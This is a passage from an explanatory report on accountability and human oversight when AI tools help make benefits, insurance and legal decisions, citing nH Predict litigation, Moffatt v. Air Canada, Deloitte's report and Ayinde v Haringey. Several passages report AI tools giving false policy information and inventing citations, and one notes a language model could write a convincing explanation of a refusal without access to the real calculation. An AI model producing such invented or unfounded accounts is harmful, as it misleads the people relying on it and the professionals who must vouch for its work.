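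UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) relies on sworn statements from two naviHealth managers. According to them, care coordinators, apparently the case managers in STAT's reporting, are nurses and therapists who may approve further care but may not deny it. A coordinator who can't establish that the care is medically necessary refers the case to one of about 122 physicians. The company says these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient and do not rely on nH Predict. It says coordinators use the tool to plan for discharge and to help choose when to review whether the patient still qualifies, though they can set other dates.

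The reported targets and this division of labour could both be real. A coordinator with a length-of-stay target has a reason to schedule her review near the predicted date and then refer the case, even though she denies nothing herself. The physician decides freely, but only on the cases referred to him. UnitedHealth argued that the coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators do not issue denials, but this overlooks their influence over when a physician sees a case. It would help to know how often physicians extended the stays that coordinators referred. If they almost never did, and coverage regularly ended close to the predicted date even for patients with different needs, the physicians' review probably added little.

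The plaintiffs in a lawsuit that began in November 2023 allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians' judgement. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation after he broke his leg and ankle, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

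Their complaint is also the source of a widely repeated claim that the tool has a 90% error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At that rate, two of every 1,000 denials would be appealed, probably among the stronger cases, so the reversals are weak evidence of how many of the other 998 were wrong.

Judges have so far decided which claims can proceed and what evidence UnitedHealth must hand over. In February 2025 the trial judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. He allowed two contract claims to continue. Both depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2025) refused UnitedHealth's request to split the gathering of evidence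 into stages.

A further order in March 2026 required UnitedHealth to produce performance reviews and pay data for both coordinators and physicians, according to ArentFox Schiff's law-firm summary, *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. These records could show whether staff were free to disagree with the tool. The court also cited a US Senate report, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Since UnitedHealth adopted naviHealth and the tool together, the increase could have come from naviHealth's staff and procedures as well as from the algorithm.

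At a hearing on 1 September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The defence responds to the argument in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not know how UnitedHealth used nH Predict. The court also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their expert evidence. At the time of the hearing, it had not certified a class or found that nH Predict replaced physicians.

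### When targets restrain arbitrary decisions

A manager might reply that staff discretion also needs limits. Two caseworkers can treat the same family differently, and the length of a patient's stay may depend on which coordinator handles the case. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals followed their own preferences when choosing among applicants, with or without AI advice. A common standard exposes such inconsistency, and an organisation that abolished all its targets would lose that check.

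The reply holds when the target allows for chance variation in the number of correct overrides. Each reviewer in the larger team handles 500 applications a month, of which about 25 carry a wrong recommendation. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake would override between about 15 and 35 (3% to 7%) in most months, depending on which files she received. A manager who enforced a target of 5%, give or take half a point, would often penalise her for bad luck. But if a colleague overrides 100 in a month, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the manager has good reason to read some of the files.

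If the files show that a reviewer's overrides were right, the tool may have a problem with that type of case, and she deserves the manager's thanks. If the overrides were wrong, she may need training or, in a bad case, a different job. A target that triggers a penalty before anyone reads the files penalises reviewers whether their overrides were right or wrong.

The organisation should also measure decisions against the eligibility rules, because a target for agreeing with the tool does nothing to limit the tool's errors. The reported naviHealth targets seem hard to defend on these grounds. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists, they made no allowance for differences in patients' health, which are a major factor in deciding length of stay.

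### Loss of the skill needed to judge

A person who rarely decides without a system may become worse at deciding alone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

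Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, and the drop remained after adjusting for other factors.

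The researchers did not assign doctors to use the software at random and had no comparison group without it. Different patients, the season or some other change at the centres could explain part of the drop. Three months on each side is also a short time to distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a temporary change in habits.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss after doctors stopped using the software. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it and then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. Among the six experienced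 doctors, it changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. The difference between the first and last phases was not statistically significant in either group.

The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using the software. They also cite a study by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the software was on. If that habit carried over into unaided examinations, the Polish doctors may have searched less thoroughly while still being able to recognise an adenoma.

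The Norwegian trial also has weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and all of them gained experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors did not find more growths with the software on, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

Other studies are somewhat reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unaided detection did not decline after they began using AI, though practice over that time could again have made up for a loss. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with the software improved trainees' later examinations, but the study included only six doctors. Overall, the evidence supports concern about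 how well people work without AI during periods when they use it regularly, but it does not establish that the damage is permanent.

None of these studies measured whether doctors became worse at rejecting wrong AI outputs, and spotting a growth on a screen differs from applying income rules. The benefits office would have to look for its own signs of declining skill. Decisions might become slower or less accurate when the tool is offline, and newer staff might be unable to explain a rule they have only seen the tool apply. The office also needs a record of how well staff decided cases before it introduced the tool, to tell a decline from a weakness that was always there.

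### What makes an oversight job doable

Research on work design, or how tasks and responsibilities affect workers, described many of the same problems before modern AI. Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, found from Swedish and American surveys that workers reported the most strain when they had heavy demands and little control over their work. A reviewer with 100 applications and no say over her queue has that kind of job. Letting her choose which files to spend more time on would help, but she would still have too little time overall, so the office would also have to limit her workload.

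*Motivation through the Design of Work* (Hackman and Oldham, 1976) connects motivation with five features of a job: using a variety of skills, completing a whole piece of work, doing something that matters to others, having autonomy and learning how the work turned out. Checking one recommendation after another matters a great deal to applicants but offers the reviewer little of the other four. The office could let a reviewer follow an application from the recommendation to the letter, phone the applicant and hear the result of any appeal.

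Adding phone duty to a reviewer's screen work for variety could make her miss more errors. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitored automation less well when other tasks competed for their attention. It seems safer to schedule the tasks at different times. For example, she might spend one morning a week deciding applications before she sees the tool's recommendation, which would also give her practice at deciding without it.

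The two work-design studies are better evidence about which jobs people can sustain than about how many wrong AI outputs people catch, which neither study measured. A manager who wants to know whether the reviewer's job is doable could also try it for a week, with the same queue, screen and targets.

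## Who is accountable for a decision or document that AI helped to produce?

An organisation that issues a decision or document usually has to answer for it, even if an AI system produced part of it. Deciding who inside the organisation should answer for it is harder. The person who signed it is easy to identify, but she may have had less than four minutes to check the file and no say in how the system works.

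### Cause, task, accountability, liability and authorship

Suppose a reviewer at the benefits office approves the mistaken refusal based on a one-off back payment, and a family misses its rent. If the family asks who is responsible, they could mean any of five things.

Responsibility can mean having helped to cause the error. The provider wrote the faulty income rule, the office installed the tool without testing that rule, and the reviewer approved the result, so all three contributed. Responsibility can also mean having a task to do, and checking the file was the reviewer's task alone. Accountability means having to explain what happened and put it right. It should fall to an accountable owner, a named person who answers for the AI-supported process and can change or stop it. Legal liability determines who has to pay compensation or face a penalty. That would probably be the office, though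 it might recover some of the money from the provider. Authorship means vouching for the content of the letter. Whoever signs it assures the family that its facts and reasons are right, even if the tool wrote every sentence.

Legal liability and blame often differ. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) notes that the law may treat a person as fully responsible for an outcome that she had too little control to prevent. The degree of control required also depends on the kind of liability. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) says that some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal link, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court order for an organisation to pay therefore does not show that the person who reviewed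 the AI's output deserves blame.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that nobody is responsible for some of the things that learning machines do.

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between different actions.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone meets this condition. The manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she accepts responsibility by using it as specified. If the machine departs from its specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
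3. A machine that learns while it runs changes its own rules. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can then predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
4. Nobody is therefore responsible for what it does in such cases.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. Matthias thinks giving up such machines is unrealistic, so he thinks society faces a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

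One reply is that people are accountable for choosing to use the machine. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon still has control in the relevant sense, because the commander could have left it off. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) mentions a similar option of holding users accountable for their decision to use an algorithm. The benefits office can't know in advance which applications the tool will get wrong, but it can know that there will be about 500 a month. It also chose how many reviewers to employ and how long they have for each file. The office can be held accountable for those choices even if nobody could have predicted the error in one family's case.

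The reply is weaker when the office could not have known about the risk. Suppose an unannounced update from the provider raises the error rate from 5% to 15% overnight, adding 50 wrong recommendations on the first day. If the office had no reasonable way to find out sooner, it seems unfair to blame it for those 50. It can still explain what happened and reverse the refusals. The office's decision to deploy the system therefore seems a better reason to hold it accountable than to blame it.

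Matthias's third step also fits the lift better than it fits a tool that changes only when its provider updates it. He considered having a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it, but ruled this out for another of his examples, a cancer-diagnosis system meant for places without an experienced pathologist. The benefits office has reviewers, but with each handling 100 applications a day, the office would be closer to Matthias's example than its staffing chart suggests.

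### Many hands and moral crumple zones

Responsibility can also become unclear when something goes wrong at a company and many people each had some control, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes as the problem of "many hands". The March update that left out one kind of housing cost is an example. The provider wrote it, the systems manager installed it, the policy manager did not ask for a test, and reviewers corrected the few errors they noticed without reporting them. Each can truthfully say that someone else could have stopped it. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that assigning responsibility after the event gets harder as systems become more complex, which is a good reason to assign it beforehand.

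Blame may instead fall on whoever was closest to the accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The human operator takes the blame despite having had limited control, which protects the technological system.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but had kept the reactor running. Newspapers still blamed human error, and a presidential commission partly did too,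 even though it had found systemic causes.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects that the public account left out the people who had designed the control room and run the plant. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea, so they cannot show how often it happens. Not every reviewer who takes the blame is in a crumple zone. A reviewer who had 15 minutes and the complete file but approved it unread should answer for that. But if the reviewer had 100 files to get through that day, whoever set that workload should do most of the explaining. Making reviewers answer for their accuracy, which researchers have tested in experiments, may make them more careful, but it does not give them more time.

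### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask how much control people need over an autonomous system to remain responsible for it. They began with weapons but intend their account to cover other systems. It sets two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. It gave the right answers until someone showed it a husky in the snow. A tool that counts a back payment as monthly income has a similar fault. It responds to how much money arrived in the account, but the rule is meant to establish what the family has to live on each month. The tool could be right about most families and still fail the tracking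 condition.

Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is able to understand what it can do and how it may affect people. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. At the benefits office, the provider's engineer may understand the income calculation but never expect to face an applicant, while the head of the office expects complaints but doesn't know how the tool treats back payments. Tracing would then require someone else who understands both the tool and her own responsibility for its effects.

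A person can also be responsible because of an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for deciding to drink and drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users should likewise check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. By this reasoning, a manager who assigns a reviewer 100 files a day can be responsible for a wrong approval that the reviewer had no time to question.

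A system can meet both conditions and still be bad. An office that wanted to cut spending and knowingly chose a tool that refuses too many people would be in control of it, and so would deserve blame. People can also disagree about which moral reasons a system should respond to, so the tracking condition cannot determine whether a benefits decision is fair.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Philosophers still disagree about the gap. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) contrasts "fatalists", who think it cannot be resolved, with "deflationists", who think existing institutions can handle the remaining uncertainty. A dispute over an airline ticket gives the deflationists some support.

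*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that travellers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt bought two flights and applied in time. Air Canada refused because its policy, explained on another page of its website, did not allow applications after travel.

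Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on the site. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees.

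The tribunal did not need to find out who had written the chatbot's answer or how the chatbot worked. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it was, so the case may not have involved a language model. The airline also relied on contract terms without producing them, and the decision does not settle whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected it.

### Deloitte's false references

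In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On 22 August a journalist asked the department about sources in the report that did not seem to exist, including two books attributed to a legal scholar who had not written them.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter of 2 September, which the Department of Finance later released. The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse computer code. But Deloitte's team had also used generative AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations, which produced the false references. The staff had training in responsible AI use and reviewed the output before using it, but they found and corrected only some of the errors.

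Letters that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released show why it demanded that Deloitte return its final payment of A$97,587.11. The payment depended on a report that met professional standards, and Deloitte had acknowledged that it broke its own policy on telling clients about AI use. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) says the department confirmed that Deloitte would repay this instalment, about 22% of the A$439,000 contract. Deloitte was therefore accountable to its client under their contract, whichever employee or tool had made the mistake.

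Deloitte told the finance department that it had informed its client of the cause of the errors, but the client said nobody had mentioned generative AI. Deloitte also maintained, in its corrected *Statement of Assurance* (2025), that the changes did not affect its findings. That may be true, but readers cannot use false references to check those findings. A further corrected report appeared on 3 February 2026, according to the department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

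Deloitte had asked its tool to complete citations as well as format them, so the tool could invent content. Someone who vouches for a document has to vouch for its references too, even though an organisation could easily class the formatting of citations as clerical work that needs no approval.

### Invented citations in the High Court

The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) dealt with two English cases in which lawyers had cited judgments that did not exist. In the first, a trainee barrister acting for a man seeking housing from a London council had signed a document that cited five such judgments. She denied using AI for her research, though she later said she might have relied on AI-generated search summaries without realising it. The court did not establish where the citations came from.

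The High Court did not need to know this to hold her to account. An earlier judge had said that she bore professional responsibility for the document because she had put her name on it. He had ordered her and the Haringey Law Centre, the charity that instructed her, to pay the council £2,000 each. The High Court referred her to her regulator and asked it to examine how others had supervised her. It also referred the centre's solicitor, because he had responded inadequately when the council told him that the cases did not exist.

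A paralegal at the centre had sent the council an email dismissing its complaint, and appeared to have written it. Attendance notes and internal emails showed that the barrister had drafted it and the solicitor had approved it, so the court found no fault with the paralegal. A decision record, which stores the evidence needed to reconstruct a decision, could protect a benefits reviewer in the same way.

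In the second case, a claim for £89.4 million, the client had done legal research with AI tools and his solicitor had used it without checking it. Of 45 citations, 18 were to cases that did not exist. The client tried to take the blame, but the court held the solicitor responsible for the accuracy of what he submitted. It said lawyers who rely on AI research have the same duty to check it as those who rely on a trainee's work. The court also called on people who run law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical measures, because guidance alone had not been enough.

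These rulings rest on duties that lawyers owe to the court, so they do not establish what a benefits reviewer's signature means in law. The court's advice on checking is more widely useful. It considered comparison with an authoritative source to be the critical safeguard. Lawyers in the American case *Mata v Avianca*, which the judgment summarises, did not make that comparison. When the American court demanded copies of the cases that ChatGPT had invented, a lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise them. Before signing a refusal letter, a reviewer should open the payslip and the income rule that it cites, because asking the tool to confirm its own letter does not check the letter against either source.

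### Assigning decisions in advance

The benefits office can avoid much of the argument over responsibility by naming an accountable owner for each decision before it uses the tool. The table shows one way to do this. The threshold is how confident the tool must be to make a recommendation. If its confidence is below the threshold, staff decide without a recommendation.

| Decision | Accountable owner | Authority needed | Information needed | Provider's part under the contract |
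|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the tool | Head of the office | Refuse or end the contract | Error rates on the office's own past cases; staff time needed for review | Disclose known limits and allow a trial |
| Configure it | Systems manager | Reject or reverse an update | What each update changes; test results on past cases | Give notice of updates and keep the previous version available |
| Set thresholds | Policy manager | Choose which applications get a recommendation | Wrong refusals and wrong grants at each setting | Explain the confidence score and let the office change the setting |
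| Approve a case | Review manager, with the reviewer deciding each case | Manager: limit the workload. Reviewer: change a recommendation without a second signature | Manager: time spent and errors missed. Reviewer: the complete file and the rules | Show the data behind each recommendation |
| Stop the system | Head of the office, with a named deputy | Pause the tool at once and accept a backlog | Complaints, error reports and the catch rate | Supply a working off switch and report faults found elsewhere |
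| Correct a harm | Appeals manager | Reverse decisions, pay arrears and reopen similar cases | Decision records; a list of everyone the fault may have affected | Help to find affected cases and pay agreed costs |

The review manager is the accountable owner for approvals because the reviewer cannot change her workload or the screen she uses. The reviewer still answers for how she used the time and information she had. Each owner should also pass the tracing test, so the policy manager has to understand what the confidence score means and expect applicants to question the threshold she chose.

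Authority to stop the tool is of little use if the office cannot function without the tool. If deciding an application unaided took 30 minutes, the team's 150,000 minutes a month would cover 5,000 applications, and the other 5,000 would wait. Whoever stops the tool must be able to accept that delay, bring in staff or put urgent cases first. The head of the office may also be reluctant to stop a tool she chose to buy, which is a reason to let the deputy pause it without asking her.

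The provider's contractual duties help the office find mistakes and pay for them. The office and the provider may also have duties under the law. The contract does not change who answers to the applicant, who has no contract with the provider and may never have heard of it.

### When two people check the same case

Adding a second reviewer may make oversight safer. If two reviewers each catch 60% of the 500 wrong recommendations a month, and each is equally likely to catch an error whether or not the other missed it, together they catch 84%. That leaves 80 wrong decisions a month, compared with 200 for one reviewer.

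But each reviewer may check less carefully because the other is there. If both catch rates fall to 30%, together they catch only 51% of errors, which is worse than one careful reviewer. Adding a second reviewer helps only if each still catches more than about 37%. In practice the result is probably worse than these figures suggest, because an error that one reviewer misses is likely to be hard for the other to spot too. Unless the office hires more staff, two full reviews would also halve the time for each, from 15 minutes to 7.5.

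Something similar happened at the Haringey Law Centre, which relied on specialist barristers and did not usually check their citations. When the council complained, the barrister drafted a reply, said she was still learning and asked if the paralegal or the solicitor could review it. The solicitor approved it, asking only that "I" and "me" be changed to "we". In the £89.4 million case, a barrister had also seen the documents and advised against the application, but the solicitor's side said he had not pointed out that the citations were fake. The High Court did not refer him to his regulator, partly because he had not put the documents before the court. It also noted that nobody had kept a record of his advice.

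The benefits office could give its two reviewers different jobs. One might check income against the payslips and the other housing costs against the rent record, with each noting which documents she opened. If the office wants both to check the whole file, the second should decide before seeing the first reviewer's decision. The review manager also has to look at some of the files herself, because two signatures on a letter can mean that each reviewer trusted the other.

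## How can an affected person trace and challenge a decision?

When the benefits office refuses an applicant, she usually sees only the letter. To overturn a wrong refusal, she needs to find out that the office used an AI tool, learn the main reasons for the result, correct the facts, reach someone who can change the decision and get a remedy. If she gets stuck at any of these steps, the refusal stands and the office doesn't hear about its mistake.

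### From refusal to remedy

Suppose an applicant earns €1,900 a month, and in April her employer also pays her €500 it owed her from the winter. The tool adds the two and records a monthly income of €2,400. This is above the €2,100 limit, so the tool recommends refusal, and a reviewer approves the recommendation.

She could appeal without knowing about the tool, because her income is €1,900 regardless of who or what calculated it. But she would probably assume that a clerk had made a one-off mistake. A charity advising 30 refused families would have no reason to ask whether the tool had made the same mistake in every case if it didn't know about the tool either.

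The reasons matter more, because she can't check a phrase like "insufficient eligibility". If the letter shows that the office counted €2,400 against a limit of €2,100, she can probably work out where the extra €500 came from, which the reviewer failed to do.

Every figure on her payslip is right, but the tool misclassified the €500 payment. She needs a way to explain what the payment was, so an online form that only lets her correct her data doesn't help.

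She then has to reach someone with the authority to change the result. A call-centre worker may only be able to read her the same screen, and a reviewer who reruns the tool on the same payslip will get €2,400 again. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that another layer of automation cannot logically have the final say on an automated decision. At the benefits office, the reviewer who approved the refusal should not have the final say either.

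Finally, the office must pay what it owes her from the date she first qualified. It should also look for other applicants with back payments, or the tool will go on refusing them.

Suppose an office wrongly refuses 120 of 10,000 applications in a month. Half of those applicants receive letters too vague to reveal the mistake. Of the other 60, 30 appeal, 20 reach someone with the power to change the result and 18 win. The office sees only 18 successful appeals and may conclude that its refusals are almost always right, although nearly seven times that number were wrong. Appeals provide useful data on errors, but a low number is reassuring only if people could realistically have appealed.

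### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For years, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that they repay childcare allowances. A parliamentary committee's December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the following month.

The authority applied the rules on an all-or-nothing basis. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her own small share of the childcare costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance. The National Ombudsman reported in 2017 on some 230 families whose payments the authority had stopped. Parents did not know what they had done wrong or which documents were missing, and the authority took far too long to answer their objections.

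Going to court did not reliably help. The committee criticised the administrative courts for upholding the strict approach for years. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, abandoned it only in October 2019. Until then, a parent could convince a judge that her mistake was tiny and still owe the full amount. The authority would have seen each appeal she lost as confirmation that it was right.

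Software played a part in the scandal. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that a model used to select applications for checks treated whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. But many families came under suspicion through investigations of childcare agencies, and officials and judges chose the strict reading of the law. The scandal is therefore better evidence of the harm done by unexplained decisions and weak appeal processes than by AI.

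### The decision record

To answer an appeal properly, the benefits office has to know what happened when it made the decision. The table lists what its decision record should contain and shows the entries for the applicant with the back payment.

| Field | What to store | The refused application |
|---|---|---|
| Input data and source | Each fact the tool used and where it came from | April payslip, which the applicant uploaded on 6 May: wages €1,900, back payment €500 |
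| System version | The version, rules and settings in force | Version 3.2, installed on 4 March; income limit €2,100 |
| Output and stated confidence | The recommendation, main figures and confidence score | Refuse; monthly income €2,400; confidence 91% |
| What the reviewer saw | The contents of the screen and the documents she opened | Recommendation, income total and draft letter; payslip not opened |
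| Action and reasons | What she decided and why | Approved the refusal: "income above limit" |
| Time spent | How long she had the case open | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Accountable owner | The named person who answers for this step | J. Novak, review manager |
| Notice sent | The letter, its date and the appeal instructions | Letter of 13 May giving the income counted, the limit, the tool's role and how to appeal |
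| Appeal result | The outcome, the reason and any wider correction | Reversed on 9 June because the €500 was a one-off; arrears paid; 41 similar refusals reopened |

The record shows that the tool misclassified the payment and that the reviewer did not open the payslip. The office therefore has to fix the income rule and find out why she approved the case so quickly.

Software can fill in most of the fields at the time of the decision, but not the reviewer's reasons. If the tool fills in "income above limit" and she only clicks to accept it, the record will contain the tool's reason under her name. Writing her own reason might take a minute. Doing this for all 10,000 applications each month would take about 7% of the larger team's time, so the office might require it only for refusals and overrides.

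### Why a log or a later explanation may not be enough

A technical log records events in the software. For this application, it might show that version 3.2 returned "refuse" at 10:42 and that user 17 clicked "approve" less than three minutes later. An engineer could use the log to check whether the system was working. The applicant asked why she was refused. The office had applied an income rule to a payment the rule doesn't cover. To find that out, someone needs the payslip, the rule and the reviewer's reasons as well as the log.

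The office could instead ask a language model to explain the refusal when the applicant complains. The model can write a convincing paragraph about the applicant's income even without access to the calculation that produced the recommendation. It might also be using a corrected payslip or a newer version of the tool. The reviewer's own account may be unreliable too, because by June she has handled hundreds of other applications and may sincerely believe she had a reason that she never had.

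The office can test an explanation of the tool's recommendation if it has kept the original inputs and can still run the same version of the tool. Suppose it believes the €500 back payment led the tool to recommend refusal. It removes the payment, leaves everything else unchanged and runs version 3.2 again. If the tool now recommends granting the application, the payment made the difference. If it still recommends refusal, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The test doesn't show why the reviewer agreed with the tool, so it can't replace her reasons.

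### Privacy and the monitoring of staff

A complete record contains a lot of personal data about the applicant and a fairly detailed account of how the reviewer works. Data protection law requires an organisation to keep only the data it needs for its purpose, so an office would have trouble justifying copying every bank statement into the record in case of an appeal. It could instead store a reference to each statement and the figures the tool took from it, provided nobody can alter or delete the original while an appeal is possible.

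The reviewer has reason to worry about the time field. A manager could use it to rank staff by speed, which would encourage reviewers to rush. If the manager instead disciplined people for short reviews, they could leave files open while doing something else. In either case, the field would stop measuring how carefully they check.

Review time is weak evidence because an experienced reviewer may need only two minutes for a simple file. The office could let appeals staff see the time spent on an individual case but give managers only team averages, unless an appeal or audit raises a specific concern. It can find out which documents a reviewer opened without recording keystrokes or filming the screen. An office that used AI to rate its reviewers from these records might create a new legal problem, since the EU's AI Act lists systems that monitor and evaluate workers as high-risk.

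### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition in principle, so the affected person does not have to invoke it.

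A decision can still fall under Article 22 even if a human signs it. Levitina describes guidelines from European data protection authorities that require the person to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to consider other information. The 20 reviewers with 15 minutes per file could probably meet that standard, but five reviewers who have to approve three-quarters of their files almost unread probably could not, at least for those files.

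The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case, concerned a decision split between two companies. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a person's score, and a lender used it to decide on a loan. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could avoid Article 22. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, explains that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of lending practice, in which an insufficient score led to refusal in almost all cases.

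An applicant could argue by analogy that the tool's recommendation is the real decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. That argument is less certain when one organisation both runs the tool and employs the reviewers. The reviewers' agreement with the tool would also be poor proof on its own, since the tool is usually right. Better evidence would be how long they spent on the case and which documents they opened.

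But the applicant can't see that evidence and may not know there is anything to ask about. Levitina warns that an organisation could read Article 22 narrowly, treat any human involvement as enough to avoid it, and decline to tell people that part of the process was automated. The people affected would then have almost no way to discover that the human review was a formality.

### The right to an explanation

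Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person subject to a solely automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

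An Austrian court found in October 2019 that this information was inadequate, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce the court's decision because they thought the company had disclosed enough. An expert appointed by a second court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its mathematical formula, the value it gave to each factor and a list of other scores for comparison.

The CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula by itself nor a description of every step would satisfy this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. CK had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used and how. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The benefits applicant, for example, could be told that without the €500 payment,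 the tool would have recommended granting her application. She could then dispute that the payment was regular income.

The company had relied on trade secrecy. The court ruled that a business which believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the protected information to the competent authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule denying access whenever a trade secret is involved. The benefits office therefore can't refuse to explain a decision to an applicant just by saying that its provider's method is confidential. The office also needs a contract that requires the provider to explain the tool because, as Levitina points out, an organisation cannot pass on information it never had.

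These rights have limits when a public office makes the decision. Article 22(3) guarantees human intervention, a chance to express a view and a way to contest the decision, but it applies directly only to automated decisions based on a contract or consent. A benefits office would more likely rely on a law that authorises the decision, so the applicant has to look for equivalent safeguards in that law. If a reviewer examined her case properly, Article 22 does not apply, though she can still obtain her personal data and have errors in it corrected. CK's case also took more than five years from the first court's finding to the CJEU's ruling, which is too long for someone who needs the money for rent.

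### What the AI Act adds, and when

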